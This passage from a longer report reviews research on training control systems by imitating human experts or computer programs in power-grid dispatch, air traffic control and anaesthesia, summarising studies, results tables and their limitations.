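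Researchers can collect operators' reasons by asking for them. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed computed layouts to operators at European grid companies and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. They turned the answers into written constraints, such as limiting the number of switching actions and coordinating with neighbouring grids. These constraints capture some of the unwritten knowledge that RTE had hoped to extract from its logs. But the operators only judged proposals, so the study produced rules and no record of anyone doing the task.

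### Copying programs instead of people

Imitation learning has since become common in research on grid layouts. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that eight of 22 solutions use it. But in the main studies of it, the "expert" being imitated is a computer program.

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, used two such programs on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Both did nothing until a line reached 97% of its limit. The greedy program then simulated every permitted action and chose the one that left the busiest line least loaded. The N-1 program also simulated the loss of individual lines after each action, and chose the action whose worst outcome was least severe. The researchers recorded the programs' actions, discarded the days on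 which the programs failed, and trained a network on 196,477 pairs of grid state and action. They then measured how many simulated days the network and the programs could each complete without the grid failing.

| | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, random outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 59.8% | 46.6% | – |
| Greedy program | 99.7% | 81.8% | 0.68 seconds |
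| N-1 program | 100% | 92.4% | 4.7 seconds |
| Network alone | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.0006 seconds |
| Network with simulation checks and the N-1 program as backup | 99.97% | 95.2% | 0.09 seconds |

The network chose the same action as the programs in 76% of test cases, but it completed 96% of days without outages. Several actions often work equally well, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake. Agreement with the expert therefore understated the network's performance, whereas it overstated performance in the driving experiment described earlier.

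Many of the mismatches occurred where the programs had taken different actions in nearly identical grid states. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the programs used forecasts of generation and demand that the network did not receive. This is again the problem of missing information, but it is easy to fix here because anyone can read the program to see what it used, which nobody can do with a dispatcher.

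Their later study tested what happens when the grid changes. The networks were trained on the full grid and on versions of it with one of six lines out of service. When a different line was out, the accuracy of the original type of network fell from 77% to 35%. The accuracy of a network designed around the grid's connections fell from 79% to 65%, and a network trained on the new outages reached 81%. The effect on the grid was smaller. Under random outages of the unfamiliar lines, the 2025 paper by de Jong and colleagues reports that the original network completed 84% of days, the redesigned one 88%, and the one trained on those outages 93%. Real grids change constantly through faults, maintenance and construction, so one year's log may describe a noticeably different grid from the next year's log.

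A program can also supply a kind of label that a dispatcher cannot. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, worked on a simulated grid with 118 substations and 2,030 permitted actions. Their greedy program simulated all the actions whenever a line exceeded 90%. An ordinary demonstration would keep only the action it chose. The researchers instead gave every action a share of the credit:

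share of action a = exp(eₐ / 0.01) / Σ exp(e / 0.01)

Here eₐ is 1 minus the loading of the busiest line after action a, and the sum runs over all actions. If three actions would leave the busiest line at 85%, 86% and 95%, their shares are about 73%, 27% and almost nothing. The network therefore learns that the first two are reasonable and the third is not.

The test score was 0 for doing nothing and 80 for keeping the grid running through every simulated week. The greedy program scored 37.9, and a network trained only on its choices scored 38.3. The network trained on shares scored 43.8, or 44.4 when it also checked its ten best options against the N-1 rule. It outperformed the greedy program it had learned from, but the median time it kept the grid running was still only about four and a half days out of seven. Human experience entered mainly through the list of permitted actions, 30 of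 which RTE had selected.

*Real-time power system dispatch scheme using grid expert strategy-based imitation learning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to adjust generator output every five minutes on a 118-node test grid. The word "expert" in the title can mislead, because the "grid expert strategy" is a set of written rules. The network was about 17 times more efficient to run than a traditional dispatch method, and it trained 14.5 times faster than a reinforcement-learning system.

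Researchers copy a program that already works mainly because the copy is faster. On a grid of just 14 substations, the N-1 program needed 4.7 seconds per decision, and the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with the size of the grid. A program can also label as many situations as researchers like, including those that the learner's own actions lead to, so DAgger is easy to run and endangers nobody. The purpose of the program's actions is always known because someone wrote it down. The simulated grids that researchers share also have no dispatchers to record.

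However, the network learns only from the factors the program uses. A greedy program that chooses actions by line loading will never avoid a breaker because it is worn. These studies are good evidence that a network can imitate a competent grid operator quickly and with little computation if the operator's reasons are fully written down, but they provide almost no evidence about learning from dispatchers.

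### What control rooms use now

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has built a decision aid called GridOptions that proposes grid layouts for the following day. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers a part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. The tool first uses a fast approximation to calculate line loadings for the relevant layouts at every time step of the day. It rejects layouts in which one fault would isolate part of the network, so it would never propose the split substation in the earlier example. From the rest, it favours layouts that stay safe for many hours. It then treats the day as a route-finding problem, with a penalty for each change of layout, and finds the routes with the lowest total penalty under many different weightings of security against effort. It narrows these down to 20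 or 30 plans and checks them with TenneT's standard simulator, and an operator chooses among them.

None of these steps involves learning from records of operators. Operators did help design the tool, and its plans significantly outperformed the ones they already knew, which TenneT used as a benchmark. De Jong and colleagues (2025) report that even simple plans from the tool could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. Koster (2025) describes GridOptions as deployed but giving advice in one direction only, in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis based partly on observation in TenneT's control room.

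A newer method from TenneT, described in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), also relies on calculation. Because operators change layouts only a few times a day, the method can search through every useful plan. For one heavily congested day on the real Dutch grid, the search took under three minutes once the loadings were ready. It found plans with few switching actions and no overloads that a rival search method had missed. Groeneveld and colleagues note that the overload calculation covers heating after the loss of any single component, but does not establish that voltages would hold, that the grid would settle after a disturbance, or that protective equipment would work correctly.

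Switzerland has gone further with a different task, balancing generation and consumption to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When generation or consumption drifts from plan, the national grid company, Swissgrid, buys control energy by paying power plants to produce more or less at short notice. The fastest reserve responds automatically and is the most expensive. Slower reserves are cheaper, but Swissgrid must order them in advance, so it needs a good forecast of the imbalance.

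Since May 2025 a system called the Optimizer has bought this energy automatically. Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), slides for market participants, says that a machine-learning model forecasts the imbalance and an optimiser then picks the cheapest mix of reserves. The system carried out 96% of activations. Its average forecast error was 51 megawatts, compared with 81 for the human operators, and projected annual costs fell from €256 million to €198 million. Better solar forecasts from market participants may explain some of the improvement, since Swissgrid (2026) says they also reduced the need for control energy.

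The Optimizer did not learn the task by copying operators either. Its model trained on two years of historical data to predict the grid's imbalance, and the Optimizer uses prices to choose reserves. It used about 26% more of the slower reserves and 28% less of the fastest one than the operators did, and it had to reverse its own purchases about 10% more often. Swissgrid describes this approach as riskier but still the cheapest overall, so a faithful copy of the operators would have been more cautious and more expensive.

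*Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an article by Steiner on Swissgrid's website, recounts that the control-room operators had doubts at first and asked why a machine should suddenly do better at something they had done for decades. They hardly used the early version, which only gave advice, until a team of interns came in to help. Operators now keep an overview of the grid and regularly check the system's results.

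### The five conditions applied to grid work

| | Routine congestion relief | Balancing | Restoration after a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill** | Met where flows are familiar | Met, though a machine does it more cheaply | Hard to establish |
| **Record** | Not met: no reasons | Probably met | Not met |
| **Coverage** | Good until the grid changes | Good until the market changes | Not met |
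| **Safe production** | Met | Met | Met only for blackouts that happen anyway |
| **Transfer** | Only if existing checks stay | Good with supervision | Unknown |

Dispatchers seem to be good at relieving congestion. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* compares real day-ahead plans with a computed optimum. In its example results, layout changes could in theory cut the quantity being minimised by 50.7%, and existing German practice already achieved about 70% of that reduction. Operators did less well in the Dutch benchmark, but new solar parks had changed the flows in that area, so experience of the old flows may have been less useful.

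Five-minute snapshots show what changed on the grid but not why, and the RTE study shows how much guesswork it takes to infer the reasons. A grid company could fix this in future logs by having dispatchers note, at the time, which problem they were solving and which options they rejected, which would add little work and no danger. Applying what a system learned from these logs would still depend on checking the actions it proposed. According to *InnOpTEM*, a German research project, operators must still examine computed layouts for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and power pushed into lower-voltage networks. With better notes and those checks in place, routine congestion relief could supply safe demonstrations for a system that proposes actions.

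Balancing is the grid task that currently comes closest to allowing safe human demonstrations. Operators have done it for decades, one forecast number captures most of the situation, and each purchase has a time, an amount and a price. But it is also the grid task that needs demonstrations least, because engineers can write down the goal and measure the result. Human examples are also becoming scarcer. The Optimizer makes 96% of activations, so new logs from the Swiss control room mostly record what a machine did.

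Logs also lose value when market rules change. On 1 January 2026 Switzerland changed how it prices imbalances, which gives market participants a reason to deliberately run imbalances that help the grid. If they correct a shortfall just as the Optimizer buys energy to cover it, the grid ends up with a surplus. Swissgrid warned beforehand that a model trained on the earlier data could not predict these reactions, and considered combining it with a second model trained on recent data. A policy trained to imitate operators who worked under the old pricing would have the same weakness.

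After a blackout, most power stations cannot restart without electricity from outside. Dispatchers start the few that can, use them to energise lines to the others, and reconnect customers in blocks small enough for the available generation. Each step depends on which equipment survived and on what crews report by phone. A log of switch positions would miss much of this information.

Dispatcher logs cover too few restorations of a national grid to train an AI for that task. Blackouts on the Iberian scale are so rare that a dispatcher could spend most of a career without restoring a national grid, and two restorations may have little in common. With so few cases, it is also hard to tell skill from luck. Logging a real restoration is harmless, but nobody would deliberately cause a national blackout to record another. Dispatchers rehearse for such events in training simulators, and for now any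 sizeable collection of human demonstrations would have to come from those rehearsals.

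## What can be learned from recorded air traffic controllers?

An air traffic controller gives one instruction at a time to one named aircraft, so the decisions are already separate items, whereas RTE's researchers had to search the grid archive for them. Most research on copying controllers concerns en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports while they climb, cruise and descend.

### Separation, conflicts and clearances

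En-route aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. These limits are called the separation minima, and two aircraft lose separation when they breach both at once. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will lose separation unless someone intervenes.

Tran, Pham and colleagues, in *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, give the standard way to detect one. If w is the position of the first aircraft relative to the second, and r is its relative velocity, they will be closest after a time of

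−(w · r) / |r|²

Suppose two aircraft at the same height are on tracks that cross at right angles, each flying at 8 miles a minute. One is 40 miles from the crossing point and the other is 44. They are now 59 miles apart, but by the formula they will be 2.8 miles apart in five and a quarter minutes, so they are in conflict. The calculation assumes that both fly straight at constant speed. Real aircraft meet unexpected winds and pilots take time to respond, so controllers aim for more than the minimum separation.

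To resolve a conflict, the controller issues a clearance, an instruction that the pilot must normally follow. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) lists the common ones for the airspace around London: fly a heading, go direct to a named point, climb or descend to a level, change speed, or contact the next controller. That airspace has 32 basic sectors, which supervisors combine into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic. One controller normally gives the instructions in each, often with a colleague who plans ahead. In a process called coordination, controllers in neighbouring sectors agree in advance where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary.

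Software already forecasts flight paths and flags possible conflicts. But *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools in use do not suggest what to do about them.

### The conflicts missing from the record

NATS, the UK's main air traffic company, has supplied researchers with data on over 20 million flights since 2016. According to Pepper and colleagues, the data include aircraft positions about every six seconds, flight plans, weather, coordination agreements and the clearances that controllers issued. Researchers can therefore reconstruct most of what was on a controller's screen at the time of a clearance.

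However, historical flight tracks contain no conflicts because controllers have already resolved them, as *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* (Guleria, Tran and colleagues, 2021) points out. A controller may have turned an aircraft 20 degrees left to avoid another aircraft, go round a storm or shorten the route. The RTE researchers faced the same difficulty with switching actions, but it is milder here. Seeing what the turn prevented requires projecting the old course forward by minutes, whereas RTE's gaps ran to 24 hours. The recorded situation is also the one the controller faced, so the situation and the action together form a real demonstration, even if the action's purpose is a guess.

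In *Data-Driven Modeling of Air Traffic Controllers' Policy to Resolve Conflicts*, Bastas and Vouros (2023) tried to imitate controllers using recorded data. They looked for pairs of aircraft at similar heights that were on course to cross tracks within 20 minutes and pass within 15 miles of each other. They trained neural networks and groups of decision trees to predict whether the controller would act and, if so, whether the controller would change an aircraft's speed, send it direct to a point or give it a new heading. All the methods had difficulty predicting the type of action.

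Bastas and Vouros suggest that they may have had too few examples and that the labels were probably noisy because the records do not show the conflicts. Their 15-mile threshold is three times the minimum separation, so it may also have picked up pairs that did not worry the controller. A conflict also often has several good solutions. *Multi-label Classification of Aircraft Heading Changes Using Neural Network to Resolve Conflicts* (2021) deals with this by storing several acceptable solutions for each simulated conflict, so that training does not penalise a network for choosing a different safe turn.

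Access is another obstacle, because air traffic services generally keep their original trajectory data confidential. Some researchers instead use the position signals that aircraft broadcast, as in *A Catalogue of Deconfliction Actions Extracted from Historical ADS-B Data*. Anyone with a receiver can collect these signals, but researchers who use them must infer the controller's instruction as well as the reason for it.

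### Recording controllers on purpose

In a simulator, researchers create the conflict themselves, so they know what would have happened without the controller. Guleria and colleagues gave two controllers the same conflicts in a simulated sector near Singapore. The controllers could only turn aircraft, and were told to resolve the original conflict and ignore any later ones the turn might cause.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
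|---|---|---|
| **Conflicts resolved** | 612 | 571 |
| **Turned the aircraft farther from the crossing point** | 71% | 43% |
| **Average time left before loss of separation** | 6.6 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| **Average sideways deviation** | 11.0 miles | 16.1 miles |
| **Average separation achieved** | 8.5 miles | 8.8 miles |

The two controllers left nearly the same margin but reached it differently. Controller A usually waited, then sent the farther aircraft behind the nearer one. Controller B acted earlier, made wider detours and was less predictable about which aircraft to move and which way to turn it. Training on their pooled records would risk averaging left and right turns, as described earlier.

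The researchers instead trained separate models for each controller. Five models ran in sequence to predict which aircraft the controller would turn, when, onto what heading, how far off its route and where it would rejoin. They correctly predicted which aircraft would be turned 95.1% of the time for controller A and 93.7% for controller B. Always guessing the more common choice would have been right 71% and 57% of the time. Most errors occurred when both aircraft were about equally far from the crossing point, where the controllers seemed to choose at random.

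These figures probably overstate what a live system could do, because the test conflicts occurred at the same five crossing points as the training conflicts. The listed inputs also include the initial heading of the aircraft that the controller turned and the distance from the conflict point to where the turn began. Nobody knows either until the controller has acted, so a live system would lose any accuracy that depends on them, as with the dispatcher's switching form.

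Tran and colleagues collected demonstrations with a web tool that showed a controller two aircraft in conflict. The controller dragged a turning point across the map until the warning cleared. They then used reinforcement learning to train a system, with a heavy penalty for failing to separate the aircraft and a lighter one for choosing a turning point far from the controller's. The heavy penalty discourages the system from averaging two safe turns into an unsafe one, while the lighter penalty favours solutions a controller would recognise. They found that the human examples improved the system's performance and made its suggestions more human-like. However, the tool pointed out each conflict and continuously updated the separation, so the recordings contain no examples of controllers noticing a conflict or judging distances unaided.

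### Do controllers accept copies of their own solutions?

Much of this research aims to get controllers to accept automated advice. They tend to reject advice that differs from what they would have done, so they might accept advice from a system that copies their own habits.

The MUFASA project tested how sixteen controllers responded to advice that was sometimes an exact but disguised replay of their own earlier solution. The controllers accepted these replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded faster, according to *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* by Westin, Borst and colleagues.

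MAHALO, a European project that reported in 2022, tried to get the same benefit from machine learning. In Italy and Sweden, 34 controllers each resolved 36 simulated conflicts, and the researchers analysed data from 32 of the controllers. The conflicts came from six scenarios, each repeated six times and rotated on the screen so that controllers would not recognise it. A neural network took as input an image of the headings that would cause a conflict, and predicted which aircraft the controller would turn and by roughly how much.

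The group models, trained on 720 solutions for the Italian trial and 1,296 for the Swedish one, worked adequately. The personal models failed for lack of data, so the researchers replaced them with models they built by hand after looking for patterns in how each controller had resolved the same conflict six times. The "personal" advice in the main experiment came from the researchers' analysis of the recordings, so it is not evidence that a network can learn one controller's style from 36 examples.

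By the standard of the theory discussed earlier, this was very little data. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the formula from Foster and colleagues limits the shortfall to about 11 percentage points for 1,296 records, and gives no useful limit for 36. The formula also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. A few MAHALO controllers did, but most varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much separation they left. Westin and colleagues also recount an earlier experiment with twelve novices, in which personal models predicted consistent people better than inconsistent ones.

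Several weeks later, the controllers received advice from their personal model, the group model and an optimiser that used no human data. Their ratings of how far they agreed with it followed no single pattern:

| | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Italy, scenario A** | Optimiser | Personal, group |
| **Italy, scenario B** | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| **Sweden, scenario A** | Personal, optimiser | Group |
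| **Sweden, scenario B** | Personal, group | Optimiser |

Part of the explanation is that the optimiser targeted about 7 miles of separation in Italy and 10.5 in Sweden. Controllers generally responded better when the advised separation was close to what they normally left. Explaining the advice in more detail did not make them more willing to accept it, perhaps because the detail made it easier to see a separation they didn't want.

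Westin and colleagues conclude that controllers are more likely to accept personalised advice, although the Italian results give that little support. Acceptance is also weak evidence of safety, because the controllers at Washington National would probably have accepted advice to use visual separation as they already did.

### Project Bluebird's digital twin

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, tests AI agents much as NATS tests its trainees. It published a group of papers on this in January 2026.

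The tests run on a digital twin, a computer model of a real system that uses data from that system. Bluebird's twin covers London's en-route airspace from 19,500 to 66,000 feet. It can replay recorded traffic, but recorded aircraft cannot respond to new instructions, so the twin switches from replaying an aircraft's track to simulating it when the aircraft enters a sector under an agent's control. The simulated aircraft vary in speed and climb rate, pilots can respond late, and the agent has only a forecast of the wind. The twin can simulate a single sector about 50 times faster than real time.

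Such a twin would suit DAgger, in which an expert labels the learner's own mistakes, because those mistakes would endanger nobody. Controllers can already watch an agent at work in the twin and take over individual aircraft. Pepper and colleagues mention five mature agents built with the twin, but the approaches they list are rules, search, optimisation and reinforcement learning, not learning from demonstrations.

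The value of anything an agent learned in the twin would depend on how accurately the twin simulates aircraft. Pepper and colleagues tested it against a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's predicted rate of descent was wrong by 566 feet a minute on average, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model. That is a large improvement, but over two minutes such an error would still use up the entire 1,000-foot minimum vertical separation. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to assure the twin for its intended use, but do not yet claim that it is assured.

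The twin also reproduces the exercises that NATS trainees take on a five-month basic course, in a fictional sector called Medway. The researchers tested this with logs from the training college, where trainees had run each of 31 exercises 32 times. They started the twin with the same aircraft, issued the trainees' clearances at the same moments and compared the aircraft's positions with the logs every six seconds. Instructors had advised that errors below 2.5 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. The average error in every exercise was well below both limits.

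Carvell and colleagues report average errors of 0.17 to 0.26 miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically for the three exam exercises. Errors exceeded the instructors' limits for up to 8% of the aircraft in an exercise, and the researchers checked by hand that these errors did not create or remove a conflict. The close match shows that one simulator can imitate another, but either could be less accurate at predicting a real aircraft.

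The college logs are almost ready-made demonstrations. Nearly a thousand runs record a known situation and every clearance a person gave, and instructors grade trainees on the exercises. Because the trainees were still learning, anyone training a policy on the logs would have to select runs by grade. The January papers use the logs to check the twin and the grading, but do not study imitation.

### How far instructors agree

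Selecting runs by grade works only if instructors agree on what good controlling looks like. Carvell and colleagues compiled 19 scenarios, each about 30 minutes long. Some were replays of trainees and the others were runs by AI agents. At least seven instructors scored each scenario independently.

The average Spearman correlation was 0.59. This compares how two instructors rank the same runs, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The two are not independent confirmations. If the same seven people score everything, W determines the average correlation:

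(7 × 0.64 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 0.58

Shuffling the scores at random gave much lower figures, so the agreement was not due to chance. The researchers call the agreement strong, and they found no appreciable difference in how consistently instructors scored people and machines. With a correlation of 0.59, two instructors could still rank many runs differently, so one instructor's grade would be a noisy basis for choosing demonstrations. The college allows for this by having a separate assessor read the written reports on several runs before deciding whether a trainee passes.

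### Keeping separation and ensuring it

Bluebird put two agents through that procedure, and neither had learned by imitation. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules, which its developers wrote after interviewing experts, talking to instructors and reading training materials. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and heights, and repeatedly adjusts them to look for a safe and efficient plan. Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen, and the assessor graded four skills. The assessor did not grade speaking to pilots, because the agents sent their instructions through software.

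| | Graded satisfactory | Graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| **Falcon, January 2025** | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| **Hawk, January 2025** | None | All four |
| **Hawk, August 2025** | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Neither agent lost separation, but both failed on safety. The assessor's comments on Hawk list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. NATS teaches trainees to give clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no further instructions, which is a stricter standard than whether the aircraft actually stayed apart.

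Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000, and another will cross its path at 32,000. One controller clears it straight to 34,000, because the forecast shows it passing through 32,000 well before the other arrives. A second controller clears it to 31,000, waits until the two have passed each other, and then clears it higher. Both methods usually work. If the aircraft climbs slowly and the radio fails, the two may come dangerously close under the first method, but the second keeps them 1,000 feet apart.

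Telling these controllers apart by counting losses of separation would take a very long test. If losses happened at random, 90 minutes without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of two an hour. The instructors could find fault much sooner because they judged the method as they watched.

A reinforcement learning reward based only on results has the same blind spot. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) criticise an otherwise realistic earlier study for penalising only losses of separation. Such a reward allows decisions that controllers would consider extremely unsafe.

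Demonstrations have an advantage here because the cautious step to 31,000 feet is a recorded clearance, so a network could learn it without anyone having to define caution. But copied policies are usually tested by how well they agree with held-out records, and that test might not show whether the network had learned the step. Many climbs have no other aircraft in the way, so a policy that skipped the step only when there was one could still agree with most of the records. Testers would have to check the climbs that cross another aircraft's path separately, ideally with pilots who respond late and radios that fail.

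Hawk's improvement suggests that faults are harder to fix in a cloned network. After Hawk's first test, an assessor noted that aircraft had missed their agreed exit heights and that plans seemed short-term. The developers rewrote the relevant rules, and both grades rose. A cloned network has no exit-height rule to edit, so its developers would need more demonstrations or another form of training to fix the same fault.

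Engineers can also build in the fail-safe standard. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath et al., 2026) describes Mallard, an agent that picks from strategies supplied by expert controllers and simulates each plan before using it. The simulations include changed winds, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes in which no instruction gets through. Mallard is designed to accept a plan only if aircraft stay safely separated in every simulation. So far the researchers have tried it only in simplified scenarios. The same check could in principle screen clearances proposed by a cloned policy.

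### Which air traffic tasks could supply demonstrations?

| | Routine en-route conflicts | Heavy-traffic sequencing | Equipment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill** | Met | Probably met | Hard to establish |
| **Record** | Mostly met, but reasons are missing | Partly met | Not met |
| **Coverage** | Good for common patterns | Unknown | Not met |
| **Safe production** | Met | Met | Met only for failures that happen anyway |
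| **Transfer** | Only with a fail-safe check and human approval | Unknown | Doubtful |

Routine en-route conflicts are the strongest case for learning from recordings. Controllers resolve them every day, usually with minutes to spare, and NATS's archive pairs the traffic with the instructions. The main thing missing is the reason for each clearance. Controllers are too busy to write notes as dispatchers could, but researchers could replay the traffic in a digital twin without the clearance. If a conflict appears, the clearance was probably meant to prevent it, and researchers could check a sample of these guesses with the controllers. The twin's errors make this method less reliable for climbing and descending aircraft than for level flight.

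None of this would remove bad habits that the controllers share, so someone from outside the unit should check its methods against a written standard before training begins. With that check and a controller approving each clearance, recorded human work could safely train a system that proposes solutions to routine conflicts. The evidence does not support letting such a system issue clearances alone. No cloned policy discussed here has taken Bluebird's assessment, which covers only the fundamentals that trainees learn first.

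In heavy traffic, controllers sequence many aircraft, often arrivals for a busy airport, into a safely spaced line. They do this daily, so recordings are plentiful and harmless to make. But each instruction affects many others. Six aircraft form 15 pairs that could come into conflict, and 20 form 190, so two busy periods are much less likely to match than two isolated conflicts. A small mistake by an AI trained to copy controllers could also delay or displace every aircraft farther back in the line, and the AI would then have to handle a traffic situation that no controller had created.

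We can learn little about sequencing from the cloning experiments, because they used one conflict between two aircraft at a time. *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (2019) at least addresses the right problem, learning to generate workable flight paths in dense traffic. Bluebird's twin includes only a simplified version of the busy lower airspace around London's airports, and Pepper and colleagues note that controllers there use a larger set of instructions. Sequencing could be a good source of demonstrations, but nobody has yet shown that a policy can learn it from them.

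Equipment failures include a lost radio, a failed radar or an aircraft that stops transmitting its height. Each is rare, and the correct response depends on which equipment still works and where the traffic is. The failure can also make the log misleading or incomplete. When a radio fails, the log may show a clearance that the pilot never heard, and a policy trained on it would learn that the instruction had no effect. When a radar fails, part of the situation is missing from both the log and the controller's screen.

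Transfer to equipment failures is doubtful because the policy might depend on the equipment that failed. A controller who loses the radar picture still remembers roughly where the aircraft were and can ask pilots for their positions. A policy whose only input is radar data can do neither unless its designers add that ability. Nobody would disable a working radar over live traffic to collect examples, and even in Bluebird's digital twin, researchers currently have to set up radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand.

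## What can be learned from anaesthesia records?

In many hospitals, monitors and infusion pumps write a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and drug doses to an electronic record throughout an operation, often once a minute. Hospitals can also link the record to what happened to the patient afterwards. This tempts researchers to search the records for doses that would have worked better, rather than only copy what anaesthetists did.

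### What the record holds and lacks

In *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a system to set the infusion rate of propofol, a drug that keeps patients unconscious. For each minute of an operation, the system received 19 numbers. Six described the patient, such as age and weight. Nine were blood pressures from that minute and the two before it, and one was the dose of a painkiller. The other three were a target pressure, the distance from it and the latest change.

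None of the 19 measured how deeply unconscious the patient was, although propofol is given to make patients unconscious. An anaesthetist in the room also sees blood collecting in the suction bottle and hears the surgeon say that closing will take ten more minutes. A record of vital signs and doses contains neither. It also doesn't show what the anaesthetist intended. Some anaesthetists deliberately keep blood pressure low to reduce bleeding, and the numbers look the same as if the pressure had drifted down unnoticed.

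Cai and colleagues found that anaesthetists' propofol rates hardly followed blood pressure (a correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.25 for the trained system). They suggest this is because anaesthetists look after several patients at once and cannot concentrate for hours. But anaesthetists may also have been responding to things the record left out, and nobody can tell from the record which explanation is right.

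Researchers lose more information when they prepare the data. Cai and colleagues started with 6,303 brain operations and kept 1,293, totalling about 284,000 minutes. They dropped operations that lasted less than half an hour, had no dose data, had large gaps in the vital signs or used an inhaled anaesthetic. This makes the data cleaner, but gaps can occur because staff are too busy with a problem to reattach a sensor, so dropping these operations can remove examples of how staff handle problems.

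### Staying close to the anaesthetist

Cai and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records by scoring results. Each minute earned 1 point if the patient's mean blood pressure was within 15% of the target, half a point if it was within 30%, and −1 otherwise, minus a small penalty for using propofol. They meant the penalty to discourage propofol mainly when pressure was near the target, but in their printed formula it is zero at the target and grows as the pressure moves away.

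The system learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future score if a patient in state s receives dose a, and favours doses with high estimates. This is dangerous when the network overestimates a dose that no anaesthetist gave in that state. The records contain no outcomes to correct the mistake, so the system will choose that dose if its estimate is the highest.

Conservative Q-learning reduces this danger by adding a penalty to the training loss:

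α × [log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, recorded dose)]

The sum runs over all possible doses, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the network's estimates are 5 for each of two doses that anaesthetists use and 9 for a third that nobody uses. The bracket is then 9.04 − 5 = 4.04. If the estimate for the unused dose drops to 4, the bracket falls to 0.86. Training therefore pushes down the estimates for doses that are missing from the records, whether or not they would have been harmful.

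Policy Constraint Q-Learning, Cai and colleagues' method, adds a second safeguard with two more networks. One predicts the patient's next state after a proposed dose. The other estimates, from two successive states, which dose an anaesthetist probably gave between them. If the system proposes 10 units and the second network estimates 6, the mismatch counts against the proposal. Both networks were trained on anaesthetists' doses, so the proposed and estimated doses should match when the proposal is familiar and are more likely to differ when it is unusual. Cai and colleagues thought that comparing the doses directly would be too strict, so their final version makes a looser comparison inside the networks.

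| | Estimated total score | Average difference from recorded dose |
|---|---|---|
| **Anaesthetists** | 59.1 | – |
| **Ordinary reinforcement learning** | 43.3 | 78.6% |
| **Conservative Q-learning** | 66.6 | 8.9% |
| **Policy Constraint Q-Learning** | 73.1 | 7.9% |

Without safeguards, the system's doses were very different from the anaesthetists'. Most of the improvement came from the conservative penalty, and a little came from the policy constraint. The final system used about 5% less propofol than the anaesthetists, 3.72 milligrams per kilogram per hour instead of 3.92. This is a small change, because two experienced anaesthetists can differ by 1 milligram on the same case, according to Cai and colleagues.

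A live system could not work exactly as this one did, because the target pressure was the patient's average over the whole operation, which nobody knows until the operation ends. The air traffic models that used the aircraft's turning point as an input had the same flaw. The researchers also chose a coarse score so that sudden events, such as putting in a breathing tube, would not distort training. That is sensible for a steady infusion, but it gives little weight to the most dangerous minutes of many operations.

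### Low blood pressure and kidney injury

*Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied offline reinforcement learning to a much larger data set of 50,021 major operations at a Florida hospital between 2014 and 2020. Low blood pressure during surgery is associated with kidney injury afterwards. Anaesthetists treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The system recommended one of five levels of each treatment every 15 minutes.

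The score was 15 points if the patient's kidneys were unharmed three days after surgery and −15 otherwise, with a penalty of 1.75 for each period of low blood pressure. The researchers trained the system on the earlier 70% of operations and tested it on the rest. It matched the anaesthetists' vasopressor decisions 69% of the time and recommended less in 21% of cases and more in 10%. For fluids, it came within 0.05 millilitres per kilogram of the actual dose 41% of the time.

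The 69% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because patients received no vasopressor in at least half of the test periods. A policy of never giving one would therefore agree with anaesthetists at least half the time.

The 15-minute averages can also hide the events the system is supposed to prevent. Suppose a patient's mean pressure is normally 80 millimetres of mercury, and during surgery it is 45 for five minutes and 80 for the next ten. The average is 68. The study counted pressure as low if it fell below 65 or 20% below the patient's normal level, so this period would not count as low.

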